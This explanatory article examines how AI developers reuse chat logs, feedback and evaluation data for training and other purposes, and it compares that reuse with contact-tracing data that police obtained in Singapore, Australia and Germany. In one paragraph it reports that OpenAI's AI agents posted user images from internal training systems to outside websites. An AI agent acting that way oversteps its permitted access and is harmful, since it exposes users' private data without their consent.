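# Function creep in AI deployment data: how logs, feedback and test data are reused for training and other purposes

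## Deployment data and the path from a chat to a training set

Deployment data is everything that a developer records while people use or test an artificial intelligence (AI) system. Chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini generate it with every message, and coding assistants such as GitHub Copilot generate it while a programmer types. Developers first collect these records to run the service, prevent abuse, fix faults and measure how well a model performs. Many then reuse them to train new models, and some reuse them for advertising or profiling. Function creep is this kind of gradual, contestable extension of a system or its data beyond its original purpose.

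This section covers how data that people leave behind for one purpose is reused for another, and which safeguards prevent this. Company policies state what a developer permits itself to do. It takes investigations to find out what the developer actually does, experiments to find out what a model retains, and surveys to find out what users understood.

### What developers record

An interaction log is the stored record of a user's prompts, files and actions and of the system's replies. A chatbot needs this record to hold a conversation because the model processes the earlier messages each time it writes a new one. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Gemini uses the last 24 hours of a chat as context even when the user has told Google not to save activity. Developers also log the circumstances of a conversation. OpenAI collects the internet address, browser type and time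 of each request, and the features a person uses, according to its *US privacy policy* (2026). These records also help it detect fraud and work out why something broke.

Feedback is a user's judgement of an output. Users may give it explicitly, for example by clicking thumbs-down, usually to report a fault. Developers may also infer it from behaviour. GitHub, for instance, says it may collect the Copilot suggestions that a programmer accepts or modifies.

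Evaluation data consists of the test questions, answer keys, transcripts and scores that people produce to measure a model. Much of it never involves a customer. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes sets of mathematics, coding and chat problems that the company runs on a new model before release. It also describes A/B tests, in which a small number of users receive the new model and OpenAI looks at their ratings and usage patterns. A customer's ordinary chat in an A/B test is also a test result, so one record can belong to more than one kind of data.

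### One conversation, step by step

Ana, an invented user, has a free chatbot account. She uploads a photo of a letter from her landlord, which shows her name and address, and asks how much notice she must give before moving out. The chatbot misreads the letter and answers "30 days". Ana replies that the letter says two months and clicks thumbs-down. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each described parts of what happens to such a chat, and the rough outline below combines their descriptions.

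When Ana presses send, the company's servers store the original copy of her question, the photo and the reply under her account. OpenAI keeps this content on its own systems and those of its service providers, in the United States and elsewhere, and limits access to authorised personnel who need to see it. Ana can still undo this step by deleting the chat. OpenAI then removes it from its systems within 30 days, with exceptions for security, legal duties and copies it has already separated from her account. Google deletes saved Gemini chats after 18 months unless the user picks another period.

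As a safety check, a classifier, a program that sorts text or images into categories, also scores the exchange for signs of abuse. Ana's question about a lease would almost certainly pass. If the classifier flagged it, the company would hold a new record about her, the score, and might keep it much longer than the chat. Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* gives limits of two years for the text of a flagged chat and seven years for the score. Opting out of training does not turn off this step. Google, for example, still uses chats to protect its services after a user has turned off saving, and human reviewers help with that work.

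Ana's thumbs-down makes it more likely that a person will read the chat. OpenAI allows authorised staff and contractors to open user content for four reasons: investigating abuse or a security incident, giving support or troubleshooting, handling legal matters, and improving models if the user has not opted out. Google's reviewers judge whether a reply was poor, inaccurate or harmful, and suggest a better one. A reviewer might correct the answer Ana received to "two months".

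The click can also send far more than a rating. If a Gemini user has turned off saving but submits feedback, Google collects the last 24 hours of that person's chats, including uploads and material from connected apps, and may use them to develop its machine-learning technologies. Reporting a fault can therefore make chats available for training that the user had chosen to keep out of it. Google disconnects chats from the account before sending them to outside reviewers, and it keeps reviewed chats for up to three years, even if a user such as Ana deletes the originals.

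Before training, the developer removes identifiers. OpenAI's *Privacy designed with intelligence* (2025) describes how the company separates conversations from user accounts and uses a language model called Privacy Filter to find and mask personal details such as names, phone numbers and email addresses. Ana's letter would be a hard case, because her name and address are part of a picture and OpenAI's examples all concern text. The picture also shows the name of her landlord, who never agreed to any use of it.

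The result is another copy of the photo, which engineers can use without seeing whose it was. Once the company has cut the link to Ana's account, it may have no way to find this copy if she asks for it. Uploaded images do end up in such copies. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI agents posted user images online, disclose dozens of third party incidents*, reported that OpenAI's AI agents had sent user images from its internal training and testing systems to outside websites. OpenAI said it could not link those images back to accounts, according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI’s rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites*.

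Engineers next select chats for a dataset. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026), a paper on learning from logs, uses a common format that treats each logged interaction as a triple: the user's task *x*, the logged reply *y* and the user's next message *u*. For Ana, *x* is her question with the photo, *y* is "30 days" and *u* is her correction. According to the paper, a single message may imply several changes, each suited to different conditions, or may give no reliable basis for training. A model that learned "notice periods are two months" from Ana's correction would give other tenants wrong answers, but one that learned to read dates in photographed letters more carefully would have improved. Ana may also have misread the letter, in which case her correction would not be a reliable basis for training.

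Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for up to five years if the user has allowed training. Users can keep a chat out of future training by deleting it or turning off the training setting, but this does not remove it from a training run that has already begun.

### How a chat changes a model

Training on the selected chats changes a model's weights, the large sets of numbers that, together with the code that uses them, make up the model. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* (2025) explains the process with an unfinished sentence, "Instead of turning left, she turned ___". An untrained model fills the blank more or less at random. Training software adjusts the weights slightly after each attempt, over millions of sentences, until the model predicts likely words well. Developers mostly add user chats after this first stage, by one of several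 methods.

Fine-tuning continues a model's training on a smaller, chosen set of examples. In supervised fine-tuning, developers give the model prompts paired with good answers and adjust its weights to make those answers more likely. Ana's question could become one of these examples, paired with the reviewer's corrected answer instead of the original.

In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, software scores them, and the developer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. The scores, or rewards, may reflect correctness, safety or whether users like the answer. Ana's thumbs-down applies only to an existing reply, so developers commonly use many such ratings to train a second model that predicts how users would rate new replies. In an April 2025 update, OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data from ChatGPT.

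A newer method needs no rating at all. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) extracts the training signal from the user's follow-up message. Its example is a user who asks for a plain yes or no to the question whether water is wet, gets a full sentence, and complains. The method calculates how probable each token (a word or piece of a word) of the original reply was, first without the complaint and then with it in view. The signal for the token $y_i$ is the difference

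$$\log \pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i}) - \log \pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i}),$$

where $\pi$ is the probability that the model assigns, $x$ the prompt, $o$ the follow-up message and $y_{<i}$ the part of the reply that came before. Suppose the model gave "30" a probability of 0.6 before Ana's correction and 0.06 after it. The difference is the natural logarithm of 0.1, about −2.3, so training makes "30" less likely in that place. Words that the correction leaves equally probable, such as "You must give", score near zero and hardly change. For this method an annoyed reply is as useful as a click, and Ana need not know that she has given feedback.

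The path from a chat to an updated model can take only hours. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, trains its Composer model on users' reactions. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe a cycle of about five hours in which Cursor collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version, converts them into rewards, adjusts the weights, tests the result and releases it. If a user has second thoughts the next morning, a model trained on their interactions may already have been released.

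After training, everyone who uses the new model is using weights that Ana's chat helped to set, though one chat among millions will rarely make a visible difference. OpenAI says its models do not keep copies of their training data, but this claim is in tension with research on memorisation, a model's ability to reproduce parts of its training data. Ana cannot undo the training. Anthropic tells users that their data will remain in models it has already trained, even if they delete it later. A developer would have to train the model again without Ana's chat to be certain of removing its influence.

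### Why developers want the data

Logs record what a person was trying to get done, what an AI system answered and where the answer went wrong, and feedback marks the failures. Text from the web seldom records these things because it is mostly finished writing. OpenAI credits "exposure to real-world problems and data" with part of its models' improvement (*How your data is used to improve model performance*, 2026).

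Jackson and colleagues give a more technical reason. Developers usually train coding models in simulated environments. A computer is fairly easy to simulate, but the person directing the work is much harder to simulate, and a model that imitates users introduces its own errors. Using real users avoids those errors.

Another reason to train on chats is the limited supply of other text. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) point out in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* that developers have already scraped as much English text from the web as they can, and that more and more websites block scrapers. A company with millions of users can draw on their chats for fresh text that its competitors cannot copy.

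The published gains are real but modest, and the companies reporting them have an interest in the practice. GitHub trained on Microsoft employees' interactions and reports, without giving figures, that programmers then accepted more of Copilot's suggestions in several languages. In Cursor's comparison, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. Both companies measured user behavior, which is only an indirect sign of code quality.

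GitHub is also unusually open about how data needed to run a service can become training data. It does not train on private code repositories "at rest", meaning code in storage. But Copilot has to process private code while a programmer is working on it, and GitHub states that it may also use this interaction data for training unless the user opts out.

### Consumer and business accounts

Whether a chat is used for training depends heavily on the type of account. King and colleagues examined the policies of six large US developers in 2025 and found that all six appeared to train on consumer chats by default. Developers usually exclude business customers' data by default. According to OpenAI's *Your data*, the company does not train on content from its business products unless the customer opts in, and since March 2023 it has applied the same rule to its application programming interface (API),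 through which other companies' software sends requests to a model. Under GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026), training on Copilot interaction data similarly covers the Free, Pro and Pro+ plans but not the Business and Enterprise plans.

Business customers also have different legal terms, because separate contracts, rather than OpenAI's privacy policy, govern the content that the company processes for them. A firm with trade secrets can negotiate its contract or choose another provider, while Ana can only look for a setting to opt out of training.

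By default, developers do not train on data from business accounts, but they may still store it. OpenAI generates abuse-monitoring logs from API use, and these may contain prompts and replies. Some API customers have zero data retention, which means OpenAI does not keep that content. Even then, it keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and legally required reporting, according to OpenAI's *Our commitment to zero data retention*. OpenAI also invites organisations to share feedback, evaluation data and API traffic, which it uses to measure and train models. The organisation decides whether to share, and the employee who typed the prompt may never hear of it. If Ana had asked about her lease from an account her employer provided, the developer would by default have left the chat out of training, but under OpenAI's policy the account's administrators could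 have read it.

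## When a new use of data counts as function creep

Many reuses of data are harmless. If a chatbot company opened Ana's chat to find out why its model misread her letter, she would probably be glad. She might feel differently if the company used the chat to show her ads for removal firms. Both are secondary uses, meaning the company collected the data for a different purpose. Lawyers and philosophers have proposed several tests for telling acceptable secondary uses from objectionable ones, and the tests sometimes give different results for the same chat.

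### Koops's definition

In *The concept of function creep* (2021), the legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops pointed out that hundreds of publications a year used the term to criticise technology regulation and data governance, yet nobody had written a paper about the concept itself. He asked why the expansion of a system is a problem at all, and why critics call it creep rather than innovation.

His definition requires a system's proper activity to change in a way that is "imperceptibly transformative and therewith contestable". The proper activity is the work the system is there to do, as opposed to everything it could do. A transformative change alters the kind of work, not just the amount. If a chatbot company stores twice as many logs to find faults, its system has only grown, but if the company starts to infer users' illnesses from those logs, the system is doing a different kind of work.

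Function creep can be hard to notice because it happens in small steps. A company might first read logs to repair faults, then use them to compare two versions of a model, then to train the next version, and eventually to train a separate product that screens job applicants. It could describe every step as "improving our services", although screening applicants has almost nothing in common with repairing faults. According to Koops, critics who use the word "creep" are pointing out that a change that looks linear is really a change in kind, and are calling for a debate about it.

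The word "therewith" links the two halves of the definition. People can argue about a new use only if they realise it is new. If nobody has acknowledged the change, nobody has had to justify it, so it remains open to challenge. Koops also uses this point to separate creep from innovation, which can change a system just as much. With creep, part of the concern is that people have not recognised that the change needs discussion. Someone who calls a new use function creep is therefore demanding reasons for it, and a company that gives good ones might keep the use.

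Suppose a chatbot company announces on its front page that it will now choose advertisements by reading chats. On Koops's definition, this would probably not be function creep, however objectionable it was, because everyone would notice the change. *Criminal Data Function Creep* (Lageson, 2026), a study of automated background checks, defines function creep more broadly as the unintended use of data for another purpose. That definition would cover the advertisements whether or not anyone noticed the change.

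Other changes may not count as function creep because the stated purpose stays the same. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (2026) argues that function creep describes outward expansion and leaves out a change of direction within an unchanged purpose. For example, a developer might train on chats to make answers more accurate, and later to make conversations longer, and describe both as "improving the model". Koops's wording, a change in a system's proper activity, seems broad enough to include some of these cases, but only if someone describes the activity more precisely than the developer does.

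### The objection that repurposing is normal

In *Change as a trace of dominant norms*, an essay for the AI Now Institute, Kornweitz argues that developers build algorithmic systems to be repurposed. For example, an employer can also use a system that controls entry to company grounds to track attendance or check whether workers wear face masks. Kornweitz concludes that function creep is the "modus operandi" of algorithmic systems, and that people who treat it as an exception overestimate how much control designers have over what happens to their work. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic, quoted in Carrigan's *the irresistible temptation for algorithmic function creep* (2015), similarly calls the repurposing of databases "all but irresistible".

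Kornweitz's main case is a partnership between the United Nations World Food Programme and Palantir, a data analytics firm with ties to US intelligence. The programme kept biometric data on people who received food aid, and local partners had entered some of this data in conflict areas. When the programme announced that Palantir would help with logistics, Red Crescent workers in Syria feared the Assad government would think they were supplying data to American agencies. The programme said Palantir had no access to the personal data. The system's activity had not changed, so Koops's definition does not apply, but the possibility of a new use had still put people at risk.

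The case shows that harm can come before any reuse. This is consistent with Koops's definition, which does not require creep to be rare. Kornweitz also objects that definitions like Koops's trace creep to the technical properties of a system. That objection seems inconsistent with Koops's paper, which draws on sociology and public policy and compares creep to ratchet effects, where a step is easy to take but hard to reverse.

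Kornweitz's broad use of the term also makes it less useful. He counts a study by Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues as a helpful kind of function creep. The researchers re-analysed a medical risk score, found that it rated black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients, and published what they had done. If "function creep" covers both an open audit like this and the secret profiling of patients, the term doesn't distinguish between them.

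Kornweitz is more persuasive about who decides what a system is for. A company that writes "to develop new technologies" into its terms makes almost any later use part of the official purpose. Koops's definition therefore works only if a system's proper activity depends on more than its operator's wording.

Neither analysis can establish how often drift happens. Kornweitz offers a handful of cases, and the hundreds of publications that Koops mentions show only how often scholars use the term. To estimate the rate, researchers would have to follow a sample of systems over time, including those whose use never changed.

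### Purpose limitation and the compatibility test

Purpose limitation is the rule in European law closest to a ban on function creep. Article 5(1)(b) of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires organisations to collect personal data for "specified, explicit and legitimate purposes" and prohibits further processing that is incompatible with those purposes. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier (2024), in *Updating Purpose Limitation for AI*, find a similar principle in the US Fair Information Practice Principles of 1973, which predate the GDPR.

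A new purpose may differ from the old one as long as the two are compatible. Article 6(4) lists five factors that an organisation must take into account:

- Any link between the old purpose and the new one. Fixing a chatbot's faults is closer to answering questions than selling insurance is.
- The context in which the organisation collected the data, especially its relationship with the person. This includes what the person could reasonably expect.
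- The nature of the data. Data about health, religion or sexual orientation, among other sensitive categories, calls for more caution, as do criminal records.
- The possible consequences for the person.
- Safeguards, such as encryption or pseudonymisation, which replaces names with codes.

An organisation can skip this assessment if the person consents to the new purpose or if a law meeting certain conditions permits it. The GDPR also presumes that scientific research and statistics are compatible with the original purpose, subject to safeguards. UK organisations may also treat a list of other purposes as compatible, including fighting crime and safeguarding vulnerable people, according to RPC's *ICO publishes updated purpose limitation guidance* (2026), a law firm's summary of the UK regulator's advice. But if a UK organisation collected the data by consent, it cannot rely on the five factors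 and will often have to ask for consent again.

A company can also avoid the test by naming model training as a purpose when it first collects the data. Training is then an original purpose, and the remaining questions are whether the company described it specifically enough and has a lawful basis, one of the GDPR's permitted grounds for using personal data. On 21 October 2026, EU governments agreed a negotiating position that would let developers rely on "legitimate interest", a lawful basis that does not require consent, to develop and operate AI. KIberblick's *Daten-Omnibus* (2026) notes that the text is not yet law and that many providers already rely on this basis, though its use for training has been legally disputed. The privacy group noyb, in *AI* (2026), called the change "digital expropriation".

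### One chat and three new uses

Suppose Ana writes to the chatbot again. She takes lithium for bipolar disorder, her hands have begun to shake, and she asks whether the medicine could be the cause. The company told her only that it collects chats to answer them. It now wants to use her chat to check for abuse, train its general models and choose advertisements.

| Factor | Abuse detection | General model training | Advertising |
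|---|---|---|---|
| Link | Close: the company must keep the chatbot secure in order to run it | Partial: Ana may get better answers, but the company may also sell the model for unrelated work | Weak: advertisements may pay for the chatbot but do not help to answer her |
| Context | Ana could expect some security checks | Ana asked for help and may not expect reviewers to read the chat | Ana disclosed her diagnosis to get an answer |
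| Nature of the data | Health data, though the scan need not record her illness | Health data, which the model might memorise | Health data, which is what makes her valuable to advertisers |
| Consequences | A false alarm could bring staff to read the chat or cost her the account | Usually small, but hard to undo | Advertisements could reveal her illness on a shared screen, or offer her loans while she is unwell |
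| Safeguards | A short retention period and few staff with access | De-identification, or leaving out health chats | Matching advertisements to the current question without storing a profile |
| Likely result | Compatible if the scan is narrow | Uncertain | Incompatible without consent |

Article 6(4) assigns no weights to its factors, so training could be judged compatible or incompatible with the original purpose. A company would have a fair case for compatibility if it removed health chats and trained only the model behind the same chatbot, but a poor one if it kept Ana's chat whole and licensed the resulting model to other firms. The result for abuse detection depends just as much on the details. If the classifier began to flag signs of mental illness and the company passed the flags to the police, that would be a very different use, even if it were still called abuse detection. Even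 when the new purpose is compatible, the company must meet the GDPR's extra conditions for using health data.

The company makes this assessment itself, which is why Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier call the criteria insubstantial and somewhat arbitrary. A regulator or court can later reject the assessment. Conaty notes in *Subjects’ data and GDPR* that organisations have received little official guidance on compatibility since the GDPR and may have to fall back on older advice.

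### Contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's theory of contextual integrity starts from the norms of a setting, such as medicine, school or friendship, and gives no special weight to a company's written terms of service. It describes a flow of information by five features: who the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind it is, and under what conditions it is shared. For example, a patient shares a diagnosis with a doctor in confidence. If the doctor sold it to an employer, the recipient and the conditions would change, and the flow would breach the norms of medicine.

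A breach makes the new practice suspect, but further argument can justify it. The next step is to compare how the old and new practices affect the interests and values at stake, and how well each serves the aims of the setting. For example, a doctor who reports an infectious disease to a health authority shares patient information with a new recipient, but the report protects other people's health.

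Ana's lithium question is harder to judge because chatbots have no settled norms. If the chat is like a medical consultation, using it for advertising clearly breaches confidence, while using it for training is a little like teaching students from case notes, which medicine accepts under conditions. If the chat is like a web search, advertising next to the answer is a long-established practice. Much of the argument is therefore about which comparison fits. Medicine seems the better guide here, even though no doctor was present, because Ana told the chatbot her diagnosis and medication to get advice about her own body.

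On that reading, contextual integrity and the compatibility test give the same results for all three uses. Narrow abuse detection is the easiest to defend, advertising is the hardest, and training depends on the details. Koops's definition gives different results because it depends on whether people recognise the change. Secretly extending an abuse scanner could be function creep under this definition, but using the data for advertising might not be if the company announces it openly.

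The tests also treat consent differently. Under Article 6(4), Ana's valid consent makes the compatibility assessment unnecessary. Under contextual integrity, consent is one of many possible terms for sharing information, and clicking "accept" does not show that selling diagnoses serves the aims of medicine.

### Purpose limitation for models

The compatibility test protects the people whose data is used, but a model trained on that data can also affect other people. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier, a philosopher and a legal scholar, imagine psychiatric patients at a university hospital who give researchers their medical records and voice recordings. The researchers train a model that predicts depression or anxiety from a voice, then sell it to an insurer, which runs it on people who phone to apply for a policy. Or they give the insurer the anonymised recordings and records, and the insurer trains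 its own model.

Purpose limitation applies while the researchers hold personal data. If their methods remove all trace of individual patients, the finished model is anonymous, and the GDPR does not restrict its sale. The law applies again when the insurer analyses a caller's voice, but nothing binds the insurer to the purpose for which the patients gave their recordings. The insurer can ask the caller to consent, and a caller who refuses may not get a policy. Parts of this scenario already have parallels. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier cite reports that UK Biobank, a medical research database, shared anonymised data with insurers. heise's *AI models* describes a company that offers employers software to recognise depressed applicants by their voices.

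One proposal would allow developers to train, use and transfer a model only for the purposes for which its training data was collected. They would have to prove what those purposes were, even if the data had since been anonymized. They would also have to assess possible misuse in advance and register models that have high-risk uses. For some models, a regulator could forbid open release and require hosted access, in which outsiders send queries to a model without receiving a copy.

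Suppose the company trains a model on thousands of chats like Ana's and sells it to employers, who use it to guess from an applicant's emails whether the applicant has bipolar disorder. Removing Ana's name would protect her but not the applicant. The proposal would make the sale unlawful, because Ana supplied the data to get an answer about her medicine.

The proposal suits a model with one task better than a general chatbot. A broad registered purpose such as "answering questions" would let an employer ask about a job applicant, while a narrow one such as "answering questions about medicines" would bar the model from helping anyone with a lease. Developers would also have to trace the original purposes of billions of documents and chats, many of which have no recorded purpose. A list of forbidden uses might be easier to enforce for general models, but it would no longer tie a model's use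 to what people originally agreed to.

### The argument for reuse

The general case for reusing chats is that it improves products and safety systems and reduces the need to scrape the web, and that users have agreed to it.

The modest gains that GitHub and Cursor reported support the claim about products, but a gain for the product does not necessarily benefit the person whose chat produced it. A company might call a product better because it sells more. Funta and Kohlenz note in *Purpose limitation and machine learning under the GDPR* that companies often reuse data for personalised advertising and customer profiling, uses that have become central to competition in digital commerce.

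Safety is a stronger reason to reuse chats. People who commit fraud or seek dangerous instructions keep changing their methods, and developers cannot anticipate every trick, so detectors need real examples of misuse. They also need harmless examples. A crude filter might mistake Ana's question about lithium for one about an overdose, and training on chats like hers could prevent that. This justifies letting the safety team use her chat, but not the advertising team. It justifies general training only where that training makes the model safer.

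Scraping does differ from using chats, because a blogger may never have dealt with the developer, whereas a chatbot user has an account, a privacy notice and usually a setting. But the argument about scraping works only if developers scrape less as they use more chats. King and colleagues say that developers have little English text left to scrape, which suggests that chats are used in addition to scraped text. Chats also contain things that nobody would publish, and details of people, such as Ana's landlord, who have no account or setting.

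The remaining question is whether people agreed to the new use. Medical researchers often rely on broad consent, in which a patient agrees to a range of future studies without knowing each one. Its defenders argue that the benefit to society outweighs the patient's loss of control. Mühlhoff and Ruschemeier reply that this reasoning does not apply to reuse that mainly serves private interests. A default-on setting is a weaker form of agreement than broad consent, because a user who has never seen the setting has not chosen anything. Surveys would be needed to find out how many users have seen it.

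A developer could instead ask permission for each new purpose, but it would receive fewer chats, and the people who agreed might differ from those who refused. If people with illnesses refused more often, the model might become worse at answering questions like Ana's. This is a reasonable argument for default-on training, but it depends on how much worse the model would be. A developer could measure that by training a model on volunteers' chats alone and comparing it with one trained with the default on.

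## Public-sector cases: contact tracing, road tolls and hospital records

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many governments recorded close contacts between people so that they could warn those exposed to the virus. Several promised to use the records only for this purpose, but police then asked for them. These systems held similar data under different safeguards, so comparing them suggests which safeguards work. A health ministry holding such records was in much the same position as a chatbot company holding interaction logs, although none of these was an AI system. Germany's lorry toll and a London hospital trust's agreement with the AI company DeepMind extend the comparison beyond the pandemic.

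### Singapore's TraceTogether

TraceTogether, available as a phone app or a small token, exchanged Bluetooth signals with nearby devices. The minister in charge, Vivian Balakrishnan, said in *Clarification on the Usage of TraceTogether Data* (2021) that it did not track locations and that each device encrypted its records and deleted them after 25 days. The opposition politician Sylvia Lim said in her speech *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill* (2021) that, from at least mid-2020, several ministers had given blanket assurances that the data would be used only for contact tracing.

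To get people to join TraceTogether, the government made the next easing of restrictions depend on at least 70% of the population signing up. Reported sign-ups rose from around 50% to 70% in about two weeks, reaching the threshold on 21 December 2020, as Singh recounted in *COVID-19 (Temporary Measures) (Amendment) Bill on Investigatory Exceptions to TraceTogether* (2021). Two weeks later, a member of parliament asked whether police could use the data. In *Oral Reply to Parliamentary Question on Whether TraceTogether Data will be Used* (2021), Tan answered that they could.

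Section 20 of Singapore's Criminal Procedure Code gave police this power by letting them order anyone to produce data for a criminal investigation. Officers could require a person to hand over a phone or token. The law already covered any existing data, so nobody had to change the app or pass a new law. Balakrishnan told parliament that he "had not thought of" the code when he gave his earlier assurance. By then, police had used the data once, in a murder case, as The Star reported in *Singapore used contact tracing data in case involving murder* (2021). They could also obtain data from the national check-in system, SafeEntry, and from BluePass, a contact-tracing device for migrant workers, according to CSIS's *Singapore’s Updated TraceTogether Privacy Policy Could Erode Public Trust*.

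In a statement on 8 January 2021, the Singapore government admitted that it had been wrong not to mention the code (*Upcoming Legislative Provisions For Usage Of Data From Digital Contact Tracing Solutions*, 2021, from what is now the digital ministry, MDDI). Parliament passed a law the next month, described in MDDI's *Amendments In Covid-19 (Temporary Measures) Act* (2021). Public agencies could use identifiable data only for contact tracing, except that police could use it to investigate seven categories of serious offence, including murder, terrorism, kidnapping and rape. These limits overrode any other law. An official who misused the data faced a fine of up to S$20,000, up to two years in prison, or both.

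The law gave police less access than they had in January, when they could have demanded the data even for a theft investigation, but more than ministers had promised in 2020. It also settled the objection central to Koops's definition of function creep, that nobody had acknowledged the change, because Parliament had now openly debated the police use and approved part of it.

Reported participation did not fall after the disclosure. Balakrishnan put it at 78% on 5 January, and the ministry put it above 80% on 1 February. But the later figure counts everyone who had downloaded the app or collected a token, including anyone who had since switched it off.

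Singapore shut the system down in 2024. According to MDDI's *Discontinuation of TraceTogether and SafeEntry* (2024), the government had deleted all identifiable tracing data by 1 February of that year, apart from records relating to a murder in May 2020. Those records were designed to last 25 days, but police will keep them indefinitely in case someone challenges the conviction or sentence many years later.

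### Two Australian apps

Western Australia repeated Singapore's mistake. Its SafeWA app, launched in November 2020, recorded a visit whenever someone scanned a code at the door of a shop, café or stadium. The state government said it would keep the records for 28 days and use them only for contact tracing. On 5 December it made registration compulsory at certain venues, through the app or by other means.

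A week later someone murdered Nick Martin, a former motorcycle gang leader, at a Perth motorsport venue. Morris and Bunn (2023), in *When Trust Fails Purpose*, reconstruct what followed. Police obtained an order for "business records" on 14 December and nine days later received data on 1,639 check-ins at the venue. By late May 2021 they had applied for SafeWA data seven times and received it three times, covering more than 2,400 people. One request concerned an assault that left the victim with a cut lip. The police commissioner, in his other role as state emergency coordinator, had issued the direction that required people to check in.

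The public learned of this only in June 2021. The health department disclosed the police orders when asked about access to the data during a routine audit of the app by the state's auditor-general, according to ZDNet's *Auditor finds WA Police accessed SafeWA data 3 times*. The government asked the police to stop, and they refused. The premier told parliament that the commissioner considered access to any information lawful unless a law expressly forbade it, as iTnews reported in *WA Police refused request to stop accessing Covid check-in app data*. Parliament then took less than three days to pass a law forbidding police access. The law had no exception for murder investigations and covered data collected since December 2020.

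Whether the data helped to solve the Martin case is unknown, because the killer pleaded guilty and no trial tested the evidence.

The federal government, by contrast, had legally protected the data from its own app from the start. COVIDSafe, launched in April 2020, detected nearby phones by Bluetooth, much as TraceTogether did. A ministerial order that overrode other laws covered its data at first, and within three weeks Parliament of Australia's *Privacy Amendment (Public Health Contact Information) Act 2020* (2020) replaced the order. The act made it a crime to collect, use or disclose the data except for contact tracing and a few supporting tasks, such as securing the database or investigating breaches of the act. The maximum penalty was five years in prison, a fine of A$63,000, or both.

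Several other provisions closed particular routes to reuse:

- The act cancelled the effect of any existing Australian law that would have permitted a forbidden use. A later law could create an exception only by doing so expressly.
- The government could not put a police or intelligence agency in charge of the database.
- Nobody could make someone install the app, for example by refusing to employ them or let them into a shop.
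- Once the health minister decided that the app was no longer needed, its administrator had to stop collecting data and delete the database as soon as reasonably practicable.

Under the act, an agency that incidentally collected COVIDSafe records while lawfully collecting other data committed no offence if it deleted them promptly and did not use them. *COVIDSafe report November 2020–May 2021* (2021), from the national privacy regulator, OAIC, relays findings by the inspector-general who oversees Australia's intelligence agencies. The inspector-general confirmed that agencies had collected some app data incidentally, but found no evidence that any agency had deliberately targeted it or had decrypted, accessed or used it.

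The regulator's last report, OAIC's *COVIDSafe report May–November 2022* (2022), gives the results of its own inspections. State and territory health authorities were complying with the act's rules on handling data, but the inspections found 20 medium and 23 low privacy risks, some caused by staff copying app data into other records. The federal health department had deleted the central database on time, and its only failure was not doing enough to tell users that collection had ended.

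This is a good record, but the safeguard was not tested hard, because police had much less to gain from COVIDSafe than from SafeWA. In late 2020 COVIDSafe had yet to find a new contact outside New South Wales, according to Sadler in *OAIC reports just 11 COVIDSafe privacy complaints*, and only three state or territory health authorities had accessed its data when the regulator inspected them. SafeWA users, by contrast, checked in more than 217 million times in its first six months. InnovationAus also found that the government had failed to produce a six-monthly report on COVIDSafe's effectiveness during a sitting of parliament, making it slower to report than the act required.

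### The Luca app in Mainz

Since November 2020, section 28a of Germany's infection protection act had limited the use of contact-tracing data to that purpose, but police later asked for and obtained data from Luca, a privately run check-in app for restaurants and events. Luca's encryption required both the venue and the local health office to agree before anyone could read a guest list, and only the health office could then see the names, according to DW's *German police under fire for misuse of COVID app* (2022).

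In November 2021 a 39-year-old man suffered fatal head injuries outside a restaurant in Mainz. Investigators looking for witnesses asked the health office for the guest list. The office obtained the details of 21 people from the operator of the Luca contact-tracing app and passed them on, and police contacted and questioned the guests. LfDI Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nach Erhebung und Nutzung von Kontaktdaten aus der LUCA-App durch die Staatsanwaltschaft* (2022), a statement by the state's data protection commissioner, gives this account.

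Press accounts differ on how the data was unlocked. The National's *Germany’s Covid tracing app data used illegally by police* (2022) reported that the health office simulated an infection. 9to5Mac's *Contact tracing app data misused by police* (2022) suggested instead that police had persuaded someone at the restaurant to report a false positive test. The commissioner's statement mentions neither. On any of these accounts, the encryption protected the list from police acting alone, but not once people with legitimate access cooperated or were deceived. The operator said it often received police requests and routinely refused them.

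The authorities at first conceded that they had broken the law, and the commissioner called the legal position clear. But two months later, after reviewing the case, the chief public prosecutor's office in Koblenz concluded that the access had been lawful, according to Ministerium der Justiz Rheinland-Pfalz's *Nutzung von Corona-Kontaktdaten* (2022). The justice minister offered to explain the reasoning, but only in a confidential session.

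Investigators had also used paper contact lists in two cases of attempted manslaughter and one of suspected gang theft. The office approved all three uses after weighing the seriousness of each crime and the usefulness of the data against the guests' privacy. It rejected the use of a contact slip to identify a man who had sexually insulted a waitress. Prosecutors were therefore balancing privacy against other interests, where the commissioner saw a flat ban. The justice minister left the matter to the courts and the federal parliament. By then restaurants in the state no longer had to collect contact details, and the state had cancelled its contract with Luca.

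### Germany's lorry toll

Another German law is more explicit about police access. Since 2005 Germany has charged lorries by distance on federal roads, which means recording where and when each lorry drives. The toll act of 2002 limited use of the data to running the toll. A local court in Gummersbach nevertheless let investigators obtain toll data in 2003. Parliament responded in 2004 by adding a sentence that prohibits anyone from transferring, using or seizing the data under other laws. The Federal Trunk Road Toll Act, which replaced the 2002 act in 2011, contains the same ban.

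The added sentence held up when investigators tried again. In 2006 a regional court in Magdeburg refused them access because of it.

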